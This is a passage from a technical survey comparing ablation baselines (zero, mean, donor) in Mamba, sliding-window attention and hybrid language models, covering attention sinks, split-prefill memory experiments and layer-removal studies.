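Jiang also warns that a probe and an ablation can easily end up at different sites in Mamba. Common code returns a layer's output and the residual stream separately, before adding them together. A probe trained on the returned residual stream is therefore trained on activations from one layer earlier. The difference was 31% of the activation's size in the middle of the model, and over 90% at either end.

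The state needs its own experiments because it can keep information that is no longer apparent in the residual stream. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, used directions associated with particular words to read and edit both the state and the residual stream in three generations of Mamba. Earlier content often stayed readable in the state after it had become more or less visible in the residual stream. Editing the state alone could make a model name a different concept. In Mamba-3, however, editing the residual stream at the same time sometimes undid a successful edit to the state, so the effects of the two edits can't simply be added.

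### Comparisons at the same site

No published study seems to have compared zero, mean and resample ablation at the same site in one state-space language model. The existing experiments cover different combinations:

| Site | Zero | Mean | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer output | Ensign and Garriga-Alonso | | Ensign and Garriga-Alonso |
| Input to the convolution | | *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* | Ensign and Garriga-Alonso; Wang and colleagues |
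| Input to the recurrence | | Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (averages for single names) | Wang and colleagues |
| State | | | Ensign and Garriga-Alonso; Wang and colleagues |
| Token-to-token weights | Endy and colleagues | | |
| Residual stream | Jiang (chosen directions) | | Jiang |

Even when a study used two baselines at the same site, the experiments also differed in other ways. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso zeroed a layer's whole output but resampled it one position at a time, and they scored the two interventions differently. Jiang zeroed only selected directions of an activation but replaced the whole activation when copying from another run.

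The closest direct comparison comes from image recognition. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies both mean and resample ablation to the outputs of Mamba and attention layers in a hybrid model. It also freezes the step size, write and read terms, separately or together, while the layer still processes the real input. One version fixes each term at its mean over 256 images and all positions, which turns the recurrence into a fixed filter. The other uses a separate mean for each position, so the terms can still vary across the image but no longer depend on which image it is. The same experiment in a language model would show how much Mamba relies on adjusting its memory to each token, without also removing the content the token writes.

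## Removing a token from sliding-window attention

Mamba's state mixes all earlier tokens, which makes it hard to remove just one. An attention layer keeps a separate key and value for each token, so an experimenter can remove a token directly. However, researchers use "removing" for several interventions, which give different results even in a single head.

### Five ways to remove a token

Suppose a window holds four tokens with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for the current query and scalar values of 10, 4, 2 and 0. Suppose also that the average value over a dataset is 3, and that the donor's token has a score of 1 and a value of 6. The table shows five ways to remove the first token.

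| Intervention on the first token | Weights on the four tokens | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.610, 0.225, 0.083, 0.083 | 7.17 |
| Zero its weight after the softmax | 0, 0.225, 0.083, 0.083 | 1.06 |
| Mask its score before the softmax | 0, 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 2.73 |
| Zero its key | 0.175, 0.475, 0.175, 0.175 | 4.00 |
| Replace its value with the mean | 0.610, 0.225, 0.083, 0.083 | 2.89 |
| Take its key and value from the donor | 0.366, 0.366, 0.134, 0.134 | 3.92 |

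Zeroing the weight has the same effect as zeroing the token's value. The other weights don't change, so they add up to only 39% of the usual total, which never happens in a standard attention head.

Masking sets the score to minus infinity, so the softmax shares out the freed weight. As *WISH* (2026) derives, all the remaining weights grow by the same factor, which is $1/(1-0.610) = 2.57$ here. Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, give a formula for the resulting change in the output. For one token with weight $\alpha$ and value $v$, in a head whose output is $o$, it simplifies to

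$$\Delta o = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(o - v)$$

Masking a token doesn't change a head's output if the token's value already equals that output, however much attention the token receives. Masking gives the same output as replacing the token's value with the attention-weighted average of the other values, so it is in effect a mean ablation whose mean comes from the same text and changes with every query.

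Zeroing the key doesn't remove the token. A zero key has a score of 0 with every query, so the token still gets 17.5% of the attention weight and contributes its original value. If its original score had been negative, zeroing the key would have increased its weight.

Replacing the value with a mean leaves the attention pattern unchanged and removes only what distinguishes this token's value from the mean. Replacing both key and value with a donor's changes the pattern as well as the value, and the two changes interact. In the example, the donor's key alone lowers the output by 1.78 and its value alone by 2.44, but together they lower it by 3.24 rather than the sum, 4.22, because the new key also reduces the weight on the new value. Huang and colleagues ran 4,608 donor replacements of keys, values or both in two small Qwen models. In all six settings, predictions that included this interaction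 had at least 89% less error than predictions that only added the separate effects. The key and value effects are harder to separate in some models, such as the one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), where each stored vector serves as both key and value.

### A window that fills up

Suppose a head has a window of $W = 128$ tokens and weights every token in it equally. Masking one token then increases each of the other weights by 11% at position 10, while the window is still filling, and by 0.8% from position 128 onwards. A token can therefore look more important early in a text simply because the window contains fewer tokens.

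A mean pooled over all positions mixes the phase when the window is still filling with the phase when it is full. With a 128-token window, the filling phase covers a quarter of a 512-token text but only 1.3% of a 10,000-token text. One remedy is to use a separate mean for each position up to the window length $W$ and one shared mean after that. This should work well in the first layer. In higher layers, the inputs may keep changing after position $W$, since they depend on more text than the window covers. In *InfiX-V1* (2026), the first layer uses full attention, and so does the layer after every three sliding-window layers, so the input to each sliding-window layer has already drawn on the whole text.

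Once the window is full, the model effectively masks the oldest token in it at every step, so masking an old token is closer to ordinary use than zeroing its attention weight is.

### Content that other tokens relay

Lower layers can carry a token's content forward after the token has left the window. Information can move at most $W-1$ positions per layer, so $L$ layers can carry it up to $L(W-1)$ positions. For ten layers with a 128-token window, that is 1,270 positions.

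DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested how much information travels this way. They gave five models a secret code followed by filler text, and let each model keep the keys and values of only the last 512 tokens. The model then chose the code from four options, so guessing would score 25%. As a control, they recomputed the last 512 tokens from scratch, which also removed any content those tokens had picked up from earlier tokens. The control scored close to chance once the code was outside the window.

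With the original keys and values, accuracy just after the code became inaccessible depended on the model:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% |

In a variant that introduced the code with a longer phrase, Mistral and Muse Glimmer still scored 89% and 96% when the code was ten tokens past the edge of the window, while Llama had fallen to 56%. Mistral and Muse Glimmer were designed with sliding windows, which may have led them to learn to pass information forward, though two models are weak evidence for that.

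If a researcher deletes the code's key and value just before the final question, Muse Glimmer's accuracy should hardly change, even though its answer depends entirely on the code, because the deletion doesn't remove what later tokens have already relayed. To remove that information as well, the researcher has to mask the code for every later token in every layer, or recompute the text without the code.

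It is unclear how far relayed information can travel in practice. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the useful reach stays on the order of $W$ regardless of the number of layers, because each step dilutes the information and residual connections favour a token's own content. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) notes that the measured reach grows much more slowly than the number of layers. The secret-code results are compatible with this, since ten tokens is a short distance beyond a window of 512.

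Relayed content can also end up on tokens that have no meaning. In an experiment from *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a model had to add two numbers, with a row of dots before the answer. Copying a donor's keys and values at the dots alone raised the donor's answer from 88th to 18th place among the model's predictions, and 12 of the dot positions accounted for 93% of this shift. Ablating the words that state the problem, but only while the model writes its answer, would leave the content relayed to the dots intact.

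The effect of removing a token also depends on which layers it is removed from. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) proposes narrowing the window only in deeper layers, on the grounds that lower layers have already passed on the content of early tokens. Ablating a token only in the deeper layers may therefore have little effect. In hybrid models, full-attention layers can also retrieve information from tokens outside the window. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) limited one kind of layer at a time to about 2,048 tokens. Long-text prediction got much worse only when they limited the full-attention layers.

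### When the first token leaves

Attention weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the window is relevant to the query. Many heads put the unneeded weight on the first token, called an attention sink. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a model with 15 billion parameters in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

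If such a model runs with a sliding window, the first token drops out of the window at position $W+1$. In a head that gave it 83% of the weight, every other weight then grows almost sixfold. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that perplexity then rises by orders of magnitude, and that keeping the first four tokens permanently available prevents this. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) uses this method to run existing models with a sliding window and without further training. The first tokens usually carry very little information about the text, so the rise in perplexity is mostly spoofing. Treating it as a measure of information would wrongly make a beginning-of-text marker the most informative token in the document.

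The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that a sink adds nearly the same vector to a head's output for every query. Replacing the original sink with a donor's should therefore change little, while zeroing the original's value vector would remove a near-constant term that later layers may depend on.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, compared three interventions on such a token in π0.5, a robot-control model. The model's attention has no window, but the experiment is a rare one that applies several baselines to the same token. They measured how much the interventions changed the planned actions at 15 starting states, and how many of 250 simulated household tasks the robot completed.

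| Intervention on the beginning-of-text token | Median change in planned actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Value zeroed | 0.238 | 140 |
| Score masked | 0.036 | 116 |
| Value taken from another observation | 0.003 | 107 |

Zeroing the value had about 80 times the measured effect of using the donor. The robot also did better without the value, by 13 percentage points in the first run and 6 in the second. The gain from masking in the second run was within the noise.

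The token's value vector is small, but it gets a lot of attention weight. In one early layer, the token received 78% of the attention and its value had length 0.73, while the language tokens received 11% and their values had a typical length of 6.19. Multiplying weight by length suggests that the two contributions are similar in size. It is harder to explain why masking the token changed the actions so much less than zeroing its value, since masking removes the same contribution and also rescales the remaining attention weights. Perhaps the rescaling keeps the head's output closer to its normal size.

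Several recent models with sliding windows have a sink built in. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), layers with full attention alternate with layers that have a 128-token window, and each head has a learned number $z$ in the denominator of its softmax:

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(s_{t,i})}{\exp(z) + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{R}_t} \exp(s_{t,j})}$$

where $s_{t,i}$ is the score of token $i$. The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than 1, so a head can attend to almost nothing. The learned sink is not a token, and, as *Heads of Security* (2026) points out, it stays available whatever has left the window.

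DeepSeek-V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash use the same method. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on a 32-billion-parameter model. Switching most layers to a 128-token window lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, from 57.3 to 54.9. Adding the learned sink raised the score to 58.3.

A learned sink also reduces how much masking a token increases the remaining tokens' weights. In the four-token example, a sink with $z = 2$ takes up most of the weight that masking frees, so those weights grow by a factor of 1.61 instead of 2.57. The same token could therefore look less important in gpt-oss than in a model without a learned sink, even if both models use its content in the same way.

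The first token may remain a sink even when the model has a learned sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that this happened in several heads after a learned sink was added, which was one reason to leave the learned sink out of the final model. In gpt-oss, attention to the first token rises and falls from layer to layer, possibly because the windowed layers lose access to it. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests that the model still needs this token because the learned sink has no value vector and can't supply a constant.

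Kimi K3 instead multiplies the output of its full-attention layers by a gate, which can shrink a head's output to zero. In the 15-billion-parameter model, this kind of gate reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce this reduction in models with about a million parameters, so the effect may depend on scale.

### Zeroing heads in RecurrentGemma and Jamba

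*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) ablates both heads and tokens in hybrid models. The models were two sizes of RecurrentGemma, which combines recurrent layers with attention over a 2,048-token window, and Jamba-Mini-1.6, whose attention layers cover the whole text. Each prompt hid a sentence about what to do in San Francisco among unrelated essays, and the model had to repeat it. The 100 prompts combined ten lengths, up to 4,096 tokens, with ten positions for the sentence. Each answer received up to five points, with partial credit for key phrases, and the results are percentages of the maximum.

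The first experiment kept only the heads with the most concentrated attention in each layer and set the outputs of the others to zero while the model generated its answer. Retrieval collapsed when around four of 32 heads per layer remained in Jamba, two of 16 in RecurrentGemma-9B, and one of 10 in RecurrentGemma-2B. With no heads left, all three models scored zero, and repeating the text and question in the prompt did not help.

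Michalak and Abreu conclude that these models retrieve only through attention. Zeroing every head might also have broken the model in other ways, but two benchmarks suggest the damage was fairly specific. Without any heads, Jamba lost about 7 points on GLUE, which tests basic language understanding, and 42 on MMLU. With five heads per layer, it lost only 6 points on MMLU. But it did slightly worse on GLUE with five heads than with none, so some of the damage probably came from an unusual combination of active and zeroed heads. Replacing the heads' outputs with means would have helped separate this effect from the loss of information.

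When Michalak and Abreu zeroed heads both while the model read the prompt and while it generated the answer, RecurrentGemma-2B's score fell to 20% even at the mildest setting, but Jamba's results hardly changed. RecurrentGemma stores the prompt's keys and values in a cache, so any damage to them persists throughout the answer. Jamba ran without a cache, so it presumably had to process the prompt again for each new token. If so, even the "generation only" ablation would have affected how it processed the prompt.

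### Keeping or omitting the answer

The second experiment changed the attention weights on individual tokens in RecurrentGemma-2B, with all heads active. There were five settings:

- *Keep* changes nothing.
- *Omit* zeros the weights on the hidden sentence.
- *Only* zeros the weights on everything else.
- *Binary* does the same as Only, then gives every token of the hidden sentence the same average weight.
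- *Null* zeros all the weights.

The rows show the setting during generation, and the columns show the setting during the prompt.

| Generation | Prompt: Keep | Prompt: Omit | Prompt: Only | Prompt: Null | Prompt: Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 50.3% | 63.0% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Only | 85.7% | 53.0% | 18.2% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Omit | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binary | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

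The model needs to attend to the sentence during generation, because using Omit in that phase lowers the score to almost zero, whatever happens during the prompt. It also needs some attention to the surrounding text in at least one phase, because using Only during generation works well after an intact prompt but gives 17.0% after Null.

Binary during generation is as harmful as Omit, although the sentence keeps its total weight. In the intact model, the weights at the start of the answer peak at the token that comes next. Averaging these weights removes the model's place in the sentence, just as a sequence mean removes position. Michalak and Abreu acknowledge that this makes Binary a poor test of whether exact weights matter.

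If the sentence has already left the 2,048-token window, Omit during generation removes nothing, so any success must come from relayed content or the recurrent state. Michalak and Abreu conclude that the model must attend to a sentence during the prompt to retrieve it from beyond the window. Relayed content seems to contribute much less here than in DeLise and Cromelin's experiment, but repeating a whole sentence is harder than recognising one token among four.

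Five of the manipulated combinations beat the intact model's 50.3%. The most likely reason for the 85.7% is that Only removes distracting text. The experimenter has to know where the answer is to apply it, so the ablation also reveals the answer's location to the model. If the prompt lengths were evenly spaced, the sentence was within the last 2,048 tokens in roughly 80 to 85 of the 100 prompts, which would put 85.7% close to the maximum possible with direct attention. The scoring may also have contributed, because a word-for-word copy earns five points while key phrases alone earn at most three. An intervention that makes the model copy instead of paraphrase therefore raises the score even if the model finds the sentence no more often.

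Removing distracting text can't fully explain the 68.8% result when Null was applied only during the prompt, because generation was left intact. Attention during the prompt may mix essay text into the sentence's keys and values, making them harder to match, but the experiment does not test this.

These gains make it risky to treat a drop in score as a measure of a component's importance. With normal generation, omitting the sentence during the prompt raises the score from 50.3% to 63.0%, which suggests that attention to it in that phase is harmful. With Only during generation, the same omission lowers the score from 85.7% to 53.0%.

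## Dropping or swapping a memory in hybrid models

A hybrid model has two memories, the KV cache and the recurrent state. An ablation can discard one of them, leaving it empty, or replace it with the same kind of memory computed from another text. Comparing the two methods helps show how much of the damage from discarding a memory comes from leaving it empty.

### Keeping only one memory

Afendulev and colleagues call their method for discarding a memory split-prefill:

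1. Run the model on a context, such as a small dictionary, and save both memories. The recurrent memory includes whatever any short convolution has stored.
2. Start again with a blank memory and load the cache, the state or both.
3. Process a question normally and let the model answer it.

The question is the same in all three conditions, so any difference in the answers comes from what the model kept of the context.

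Two of the four tasks require exact recall. The model has to look up a value in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries, or name the item at a given position in a list of 4 to 10. The other two test the style of the answer. The context contains either an instruction to answer only in a certain language or a description of a persona, such as a pirate or a samurai, and an ordinary question in English follows. A language classifier scored the language, and another language model scored the persona.

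| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both | Cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-3B: both | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| List | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Language | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Persona | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

Afendulev and colleagues conclude that attention recalls the content of the text, while the recurrent state controls how the model responds. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B which language it should use, the model with only the cache gave the language's English name 90% of the time, so the cache does contain the language instruction. But the model almost never answered in that language.

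The state also keeps some information about which words occurred. After reading a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream", Qwen3.5-4B with only the state wrongly said 87% of the time that a related word, such as "sleep", had been in the list. It made this mistake 10% of the time for unrelated words. With only the cache, it never made this mistake.

The pattern is less clear in some of the other seven models. In the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Falcon-H1, the persona survived slightly better with only the cache than with only the state. Jamba2-3B did better on the dictionary task without its state (0.77) than with both memories (0.59), so the state seems to have interfered.

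Split-prefill can also fail without an error message. Many public implementations use a restored state only when the model processes one token at a time. If the question is processed as a block, the recurrence starts from zero, and a "state only" run measures a model with no context. Afendulev and colleagues therefore check that restoring the state changes the logits. In one model, the logits didn't change until they fed in the question token by token.

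### An empty state beside a full cache

The model normally updates both memories at every position. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that resetting one breaks the consistency between them that the model relies on, and that this could explain part of the collapse.

In normal use, the state is empty only at the start of a text, when the cache is empty too. After a context of 300 tokens, a cache-only run combines an empty state with 300 stored keys and values. In a state-only run, the state summarises 300 tokens, but the cache is empty and the question starts at position 0. Filling the cache with zero keys would not solve this, because attention gives zero keys some weight. Dropping the cache also removes the first token, which many heads use as an attention sink, although the first token of the question may take over that role.

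An empty state can also cause spoofing. It makes the recurrent layers process the English question as if it opened the text, and the usual response to an English question is an English answer. The language score of 1% could therefore come from the missing instruction, the false signal that the text has just begun, or both. Using a state from an equally long context with no language instruction instead of an empty one would help separate these explanations, but the experiments did not include this test.

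### Joining the memories of two texts

A state swap avoids leaving either memory empty. Suppose context A contains a dictionary and an instruction to answer in French, while context B gives different values for the same keys and an instruction to answer in German. The experimenter runs the model on each context, combines A's cache with B's state, and asks for the value of one key. The model answers in German with the value from A.

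In Qwen3.5-4B, the value followed the cache and the language followed the state in every test. In Falcon-H1-3B, both held in 99% of tests. The value followed the cache in almost every test in all nine models. The language followed the state less consistently, and the share of tests in which both held fell to between 87% and 89% in Falcon-H1-7B and to about 71% in Falcon-H1-34B.

This addresses much of the concern about resetting. Both memories come from well-formed texts, so an empty memory cannot explain the result. The combination still never occurred in training, but a malfunctioning model would be unlikely to give the right value in the right language.

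However, both contexts contain a dictionary and an instruction, so the swap puts the two memories in conflict. It shows which memory has the stronger effect, but the other may still have some influence. Suppose the cache adds 6 to the logit of its value and the state adds 1 to the logit of its own. The cache's value gets the higher logit every time, even though the state has multiplied the odds of the other value by $e^1 \approx 2.7$. For the same reason, the swap doesn't show whether the cache could set the language without a competing instruction in the state.

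### Removing every layer of one kind

A cruder approach is to disable all the recurrent layers, or all the attention layers, throughout the run. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) did this in two small models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The intact models had perplexities of 7.6 (Qwen3.5-0.8B) and 5.6 (Falcon-H1-0.5B).

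| Model | Part removed | Perplexity | Multiple of intact | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18 linear-attention layers | 268,337 | 35,200 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6 full-attention layers | 625 | 82 | 4.4 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | all Mamba-2 paths | 295 | 53 | 4.0 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | all attention paths | 17.7 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training such models, cites the Qwen figures as evidence that the linear layers are the "backbone". Borobia and colleagues more cautiously call these layers the dominant contributor to next-token prediction under the interventions they tested.

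Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it makes the contrast look more extreme. The perplexity multiple for Qwen's linear layers is about 430 times the multiple for its attention layers, but the increase in loss is only 2.4 times as large.

The interventions also remove different amounts of the network. In Qwen, the experiment passes a layer's input straight to the next layer, which removes the skipped layer's MLP block along with its recurrence or attention. Removing the linear layers therefore removes three quarters of the network, while removing the attention layers removes one quarter. In Falcon-H1, where attention and Mamba-2 run side by side, the experiment zeros the output of one path and leaves the other path and the MLP block in place. The Falcon-H1 figures therefore compare the two mechanisms more fairly, and they can't be compared directly with Qwen's.

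### What the random removals show

To control for the number of layers, Borobia and colleagues removed random sets of Qwen's layers, with five trials for each set size. Removing 18 random layers gave an average perplexity of about 1.75 million, 6.5 times as high as removing the 18 linear ones. Removing six random layers gave an average of 41,154, 66 times as high as removing attention.

The average for six layers is misleading, though, because one of the five trials removed layer 0, the first linear layer, and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350. That is the fairer comparison, since the six attention layers don't include layer 0. Removing attention gave a perplexity of 625, so it did more damage than removing a typical set of six layers, but four trials are too few to be confident in this.

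Removing layer 0 and five others did nearly as much damage as removing all 18 linear layers. Much of the 35,200-fold increase, which makes linear attention look so important, could therefore come from layer 0 alone.

Benchmark scores were even less informative about which mechanism matters. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 0.202 without Qwen's linear layers and 0.210 without its attention layers, compared with 0.199 and 0.206 after removing the same numbers of random layers. All four averages are close to chance, so they can't be used to compare the effects of removing different layers.

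Removing non-recurrent layers can also cause huge increases in perplexity. In the transformer Qwen2.5-0.5B, removing six random layers multiplied perplexity by about 640,000 on average.

### Importance or breakdown

Qwen3.5's vocabulary has about 250,000 tokens, so a model that assigned them equal probability would have a perplexity of about 250,000. Qwen3.5-0.8B without its linear layers has a slightly higher perplexity. A model with no information about the text would do far better by predicting each token according to how common it is. Much of the damage must therefore come from the remaining layers receiving inputs unlike any in their training.

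The figure is still useful for compressing the model, which was Borobia and colleagues' purpose, because it shows that one can't delete these layers without retraining. But it doesn't measure how much the model relies on its recurrent memory.

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) give a better breakdown for the first three layers of the larger Qwen3.5-9B, all of which use linear attention. They compared several replacements and tested whether the model could look up a value in an eight-entry dictionary.

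| First three layers | Perplexity | Increase in loss | Dictionary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Replaced with a linear map of each token | 44.7 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Linear-attention outputs zeroed, MLP blocks kept | 1,059 | 4.6 | 0.00 |
| Removed | about 60,000 | 8.6 | 0.00 |

They fitted the linear map to reproduce the layers' normal output from their input, one token at a time. The map can't move information between tokens, so it has no memory. Yet replacing the layers with it raised the loss by only 1.4, compared with 8.6 for removing them, and left dictionary accuracy intact. Most of the damage from removing these layers therefore comes from losing their processing of each token separately, which later layers need. The experiment covers only 3 of the model's 24 linear layers, and the others may rely more on memory.

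In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) compared zero and mean ablation in Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention. In their two-step task, a story states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and the model has to say where the ball is. They replaced the outputs of five Mamba-2 layers at the final token with either zeros or each layer's mean output over other prompts. The intact model's accuracy was 69.8%.

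| Mamba-2 layers replaced | Drop with means | Drop with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Five after the last attention layer | 2.5 points | 19.1 points |
| Five earlier layers | 7.6 points | 37.5 points |

Zero ablation did five to eight times as much damage as mean ablation in the same layers. Under both baselines, ablating the earlier layers did more damage than ablating the later ones, so here the choice of baseline changed the size of the effects but not their order. A researcher who used only zero ablation would have concluded that the model relies heavily on the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, but the drop in performance under mean ablation is barely distinguishable from zero.

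### Heads for in-context learning

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) used both baselines to study prompts that teach a task through examples. Some tasks drew on knowledge from training, such as naming a country's capital. Others, such as recognising hate speech, required the model to understand a passage in the prompt. The models included two hybrids: Zamba2, which alternates Mamba-2 and attention layers, and Hymba, which runs Mamba and attention side by side.

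To rank heads, they averaged each head's output at the last token over prompts with correct examples, separately for each task. They then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled examples and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. They ablated the top 2% to 20% of heads at the last token, replacing their outputs with either zeros or each head's mean over all tasks of the same category, and compared the result with ablating lower-ranked heads.

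Mean ablation lowered a pure Mamba-2 model's performance about as much as the other models', although adding the averaged outputs to its heads had barely helped it. In Hymba, ablating lower-ranked heads did more damage than ablating the top-ranked Mamba heads, so the ranking had missed heads that were important to performance.

A further experiment replaced each of Hymba's heads with its mean, one at a time. On tasks that used stored knowledge, replacing the Mamba head in the first layer consistently caused the largest drop in performance. On tasks about a passage, attention heads generally mattered more. This comparison tends to make the Mamba heads look more important, because each Hymba layer has 25 attention heads but only one Mamba head, which carries the layer's entire recurrent output.

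Wang and colleagues also plotted the results with zeros for both categories of task, but drew no separate conclusions from them. They preferred mean values because zeros can push a model outside its normal range. Without a numerical comparison, it is unclear how much the baseline mattered for these heads.

Their main conclusion is that attention heads drive in-context learning in hybrids. This rests largely on the experiments that added averaged outputs, in which attention heads improved performance much more than Mamba heads in both hybrids. The mean ablations of single heads in Hymba support the conclusion only for some tasks. These experiments also change only a head's output at the last token, so they leave the recurrent state unchanged.

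The importance of the first recurrent layer has broader support. The layer stood out when Borobia and colleagues skipped it in Qwen and zeroed it in Falcon-H1, and when Wang and colleagues replaced it with its mean in Hymba. The linear-map experiment suggests that, at least in Qwen, the layer's importance may have little to do with memory.

### How recurrent layers take part in retrieval

Several experiments seem to show that recurrence contributes nothing to exact recall. State-only runs scored zero, and Michalak and Abreu found that zeroing all attention heads eliminated retrieval. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, zeroed single heads in a hybrid they had built from a Llama transformer. Eleven of its 20 attention heads were crucial for looking up values, compared with only 5 of its 492 recurrent heads. However, they had kept those 20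 attention heads because zeroing them in the original transformer harmed the same task.

Zeng and colleagues found a role for recurrence that these experiments could miss. In Qwen3.5-9B, the attention layer that first finds the right dictionary entry comes just after a block of three linear-attention layers. Zeroing that block's linear-attention output left accuracy at 100%. But when they replaced that output at the final token with the one from a prompt that asked about another key, the model gave the other key's value 99% of the time. Transplanting the block's recurrent state had the same effect.

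Both results are correct. Without the block's output, the attention layer's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers still found the answer. With the donor's output, all of these layers looked up the wrong key. The block therefore determines which entry the model retrieves, although the model can find the right one without it. Smaller models were less able to compensate. Zeroing the corresponding block lowered accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in a one-billion-parameter Granite model.

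This may also explain why retrieval survived in the cache-only runs. Split-prefill empties the state before the question, but the recurrent layers then process the question normally and can still identify the key to look up, because the question contains it. The cache-only score shows that the model doesn't need the state it built from the dictionary, but not that it could retrieve anything without recurrent layers.

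In some hybrids, the recurrent state can also supply a stored fact. Kale and colleagues changed only the states of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, so no later attention layer could retrieve the fact. They used two donor prompts that were identical except that one placed Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and the other swapped the two places. Any general disturbance from using another prompt's state should affect both runs alike, so the difference between the runs isolates the effect of the swapped fact.

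In Nemotron-H, the exchange multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 2.7. It had a similar but smaller effect in three other hybrids and none in three more. Nemotron-H's accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, because the attention layers had usually determined the answer already. When Kale and colleagues left out the last attention layer's update at the final token, the share of stories in which the top answer was the place from the donor's state rose by 22 percentage points. The effect almost disappeared when the answers were room numbers instead of places, and they could not determine why.

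Retraining provides evidence that doesn't depend on a baseline. Bick and colleagues trained versions of their hybrid with smaller states. Cutting the state to an eighth of its size lowered the hybrid's score on retrieval-heavy tasks from 95.8% to 90.0% of the original transformer's, but did not lower scores on tasks that mainly test knowledge. The state apparently helps somewhat with retrieval even when attention does most of it.

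### The division of labour under different baselines

The claim that attention retrieves and recurrence sets the manner of response has several parts, and the evidence for them differs:

| Part of the claim | With zeros or an empty memory | With a real memory or activation from another text |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values come mainly from the cache | supported in all nine models | supported in all nine models |
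| The state sets the language | supported, but weakly in Falcon-H1-34B | supported, but less consistently in Falcon-H1-34B |
| The cache can't set the language by itself | supported in most models | not tested |
| The state sets the persona | supported in seven of nine models | not tested |
| The state keeps the gist of a list but not its exact words | supported in most models tested | not tested |
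| Recurrence plays no part in retrieval | supported in some experiments | contradicted |

The results on values and language are the best supported, because they hold whether the competing memory is empty or full. The claim about persona may well be true too, but so far it depends on a state that normally occurs only at the start of a text. Combining the cache from a pirate context with the state from a samurai context would test the persona claim with the existing method.
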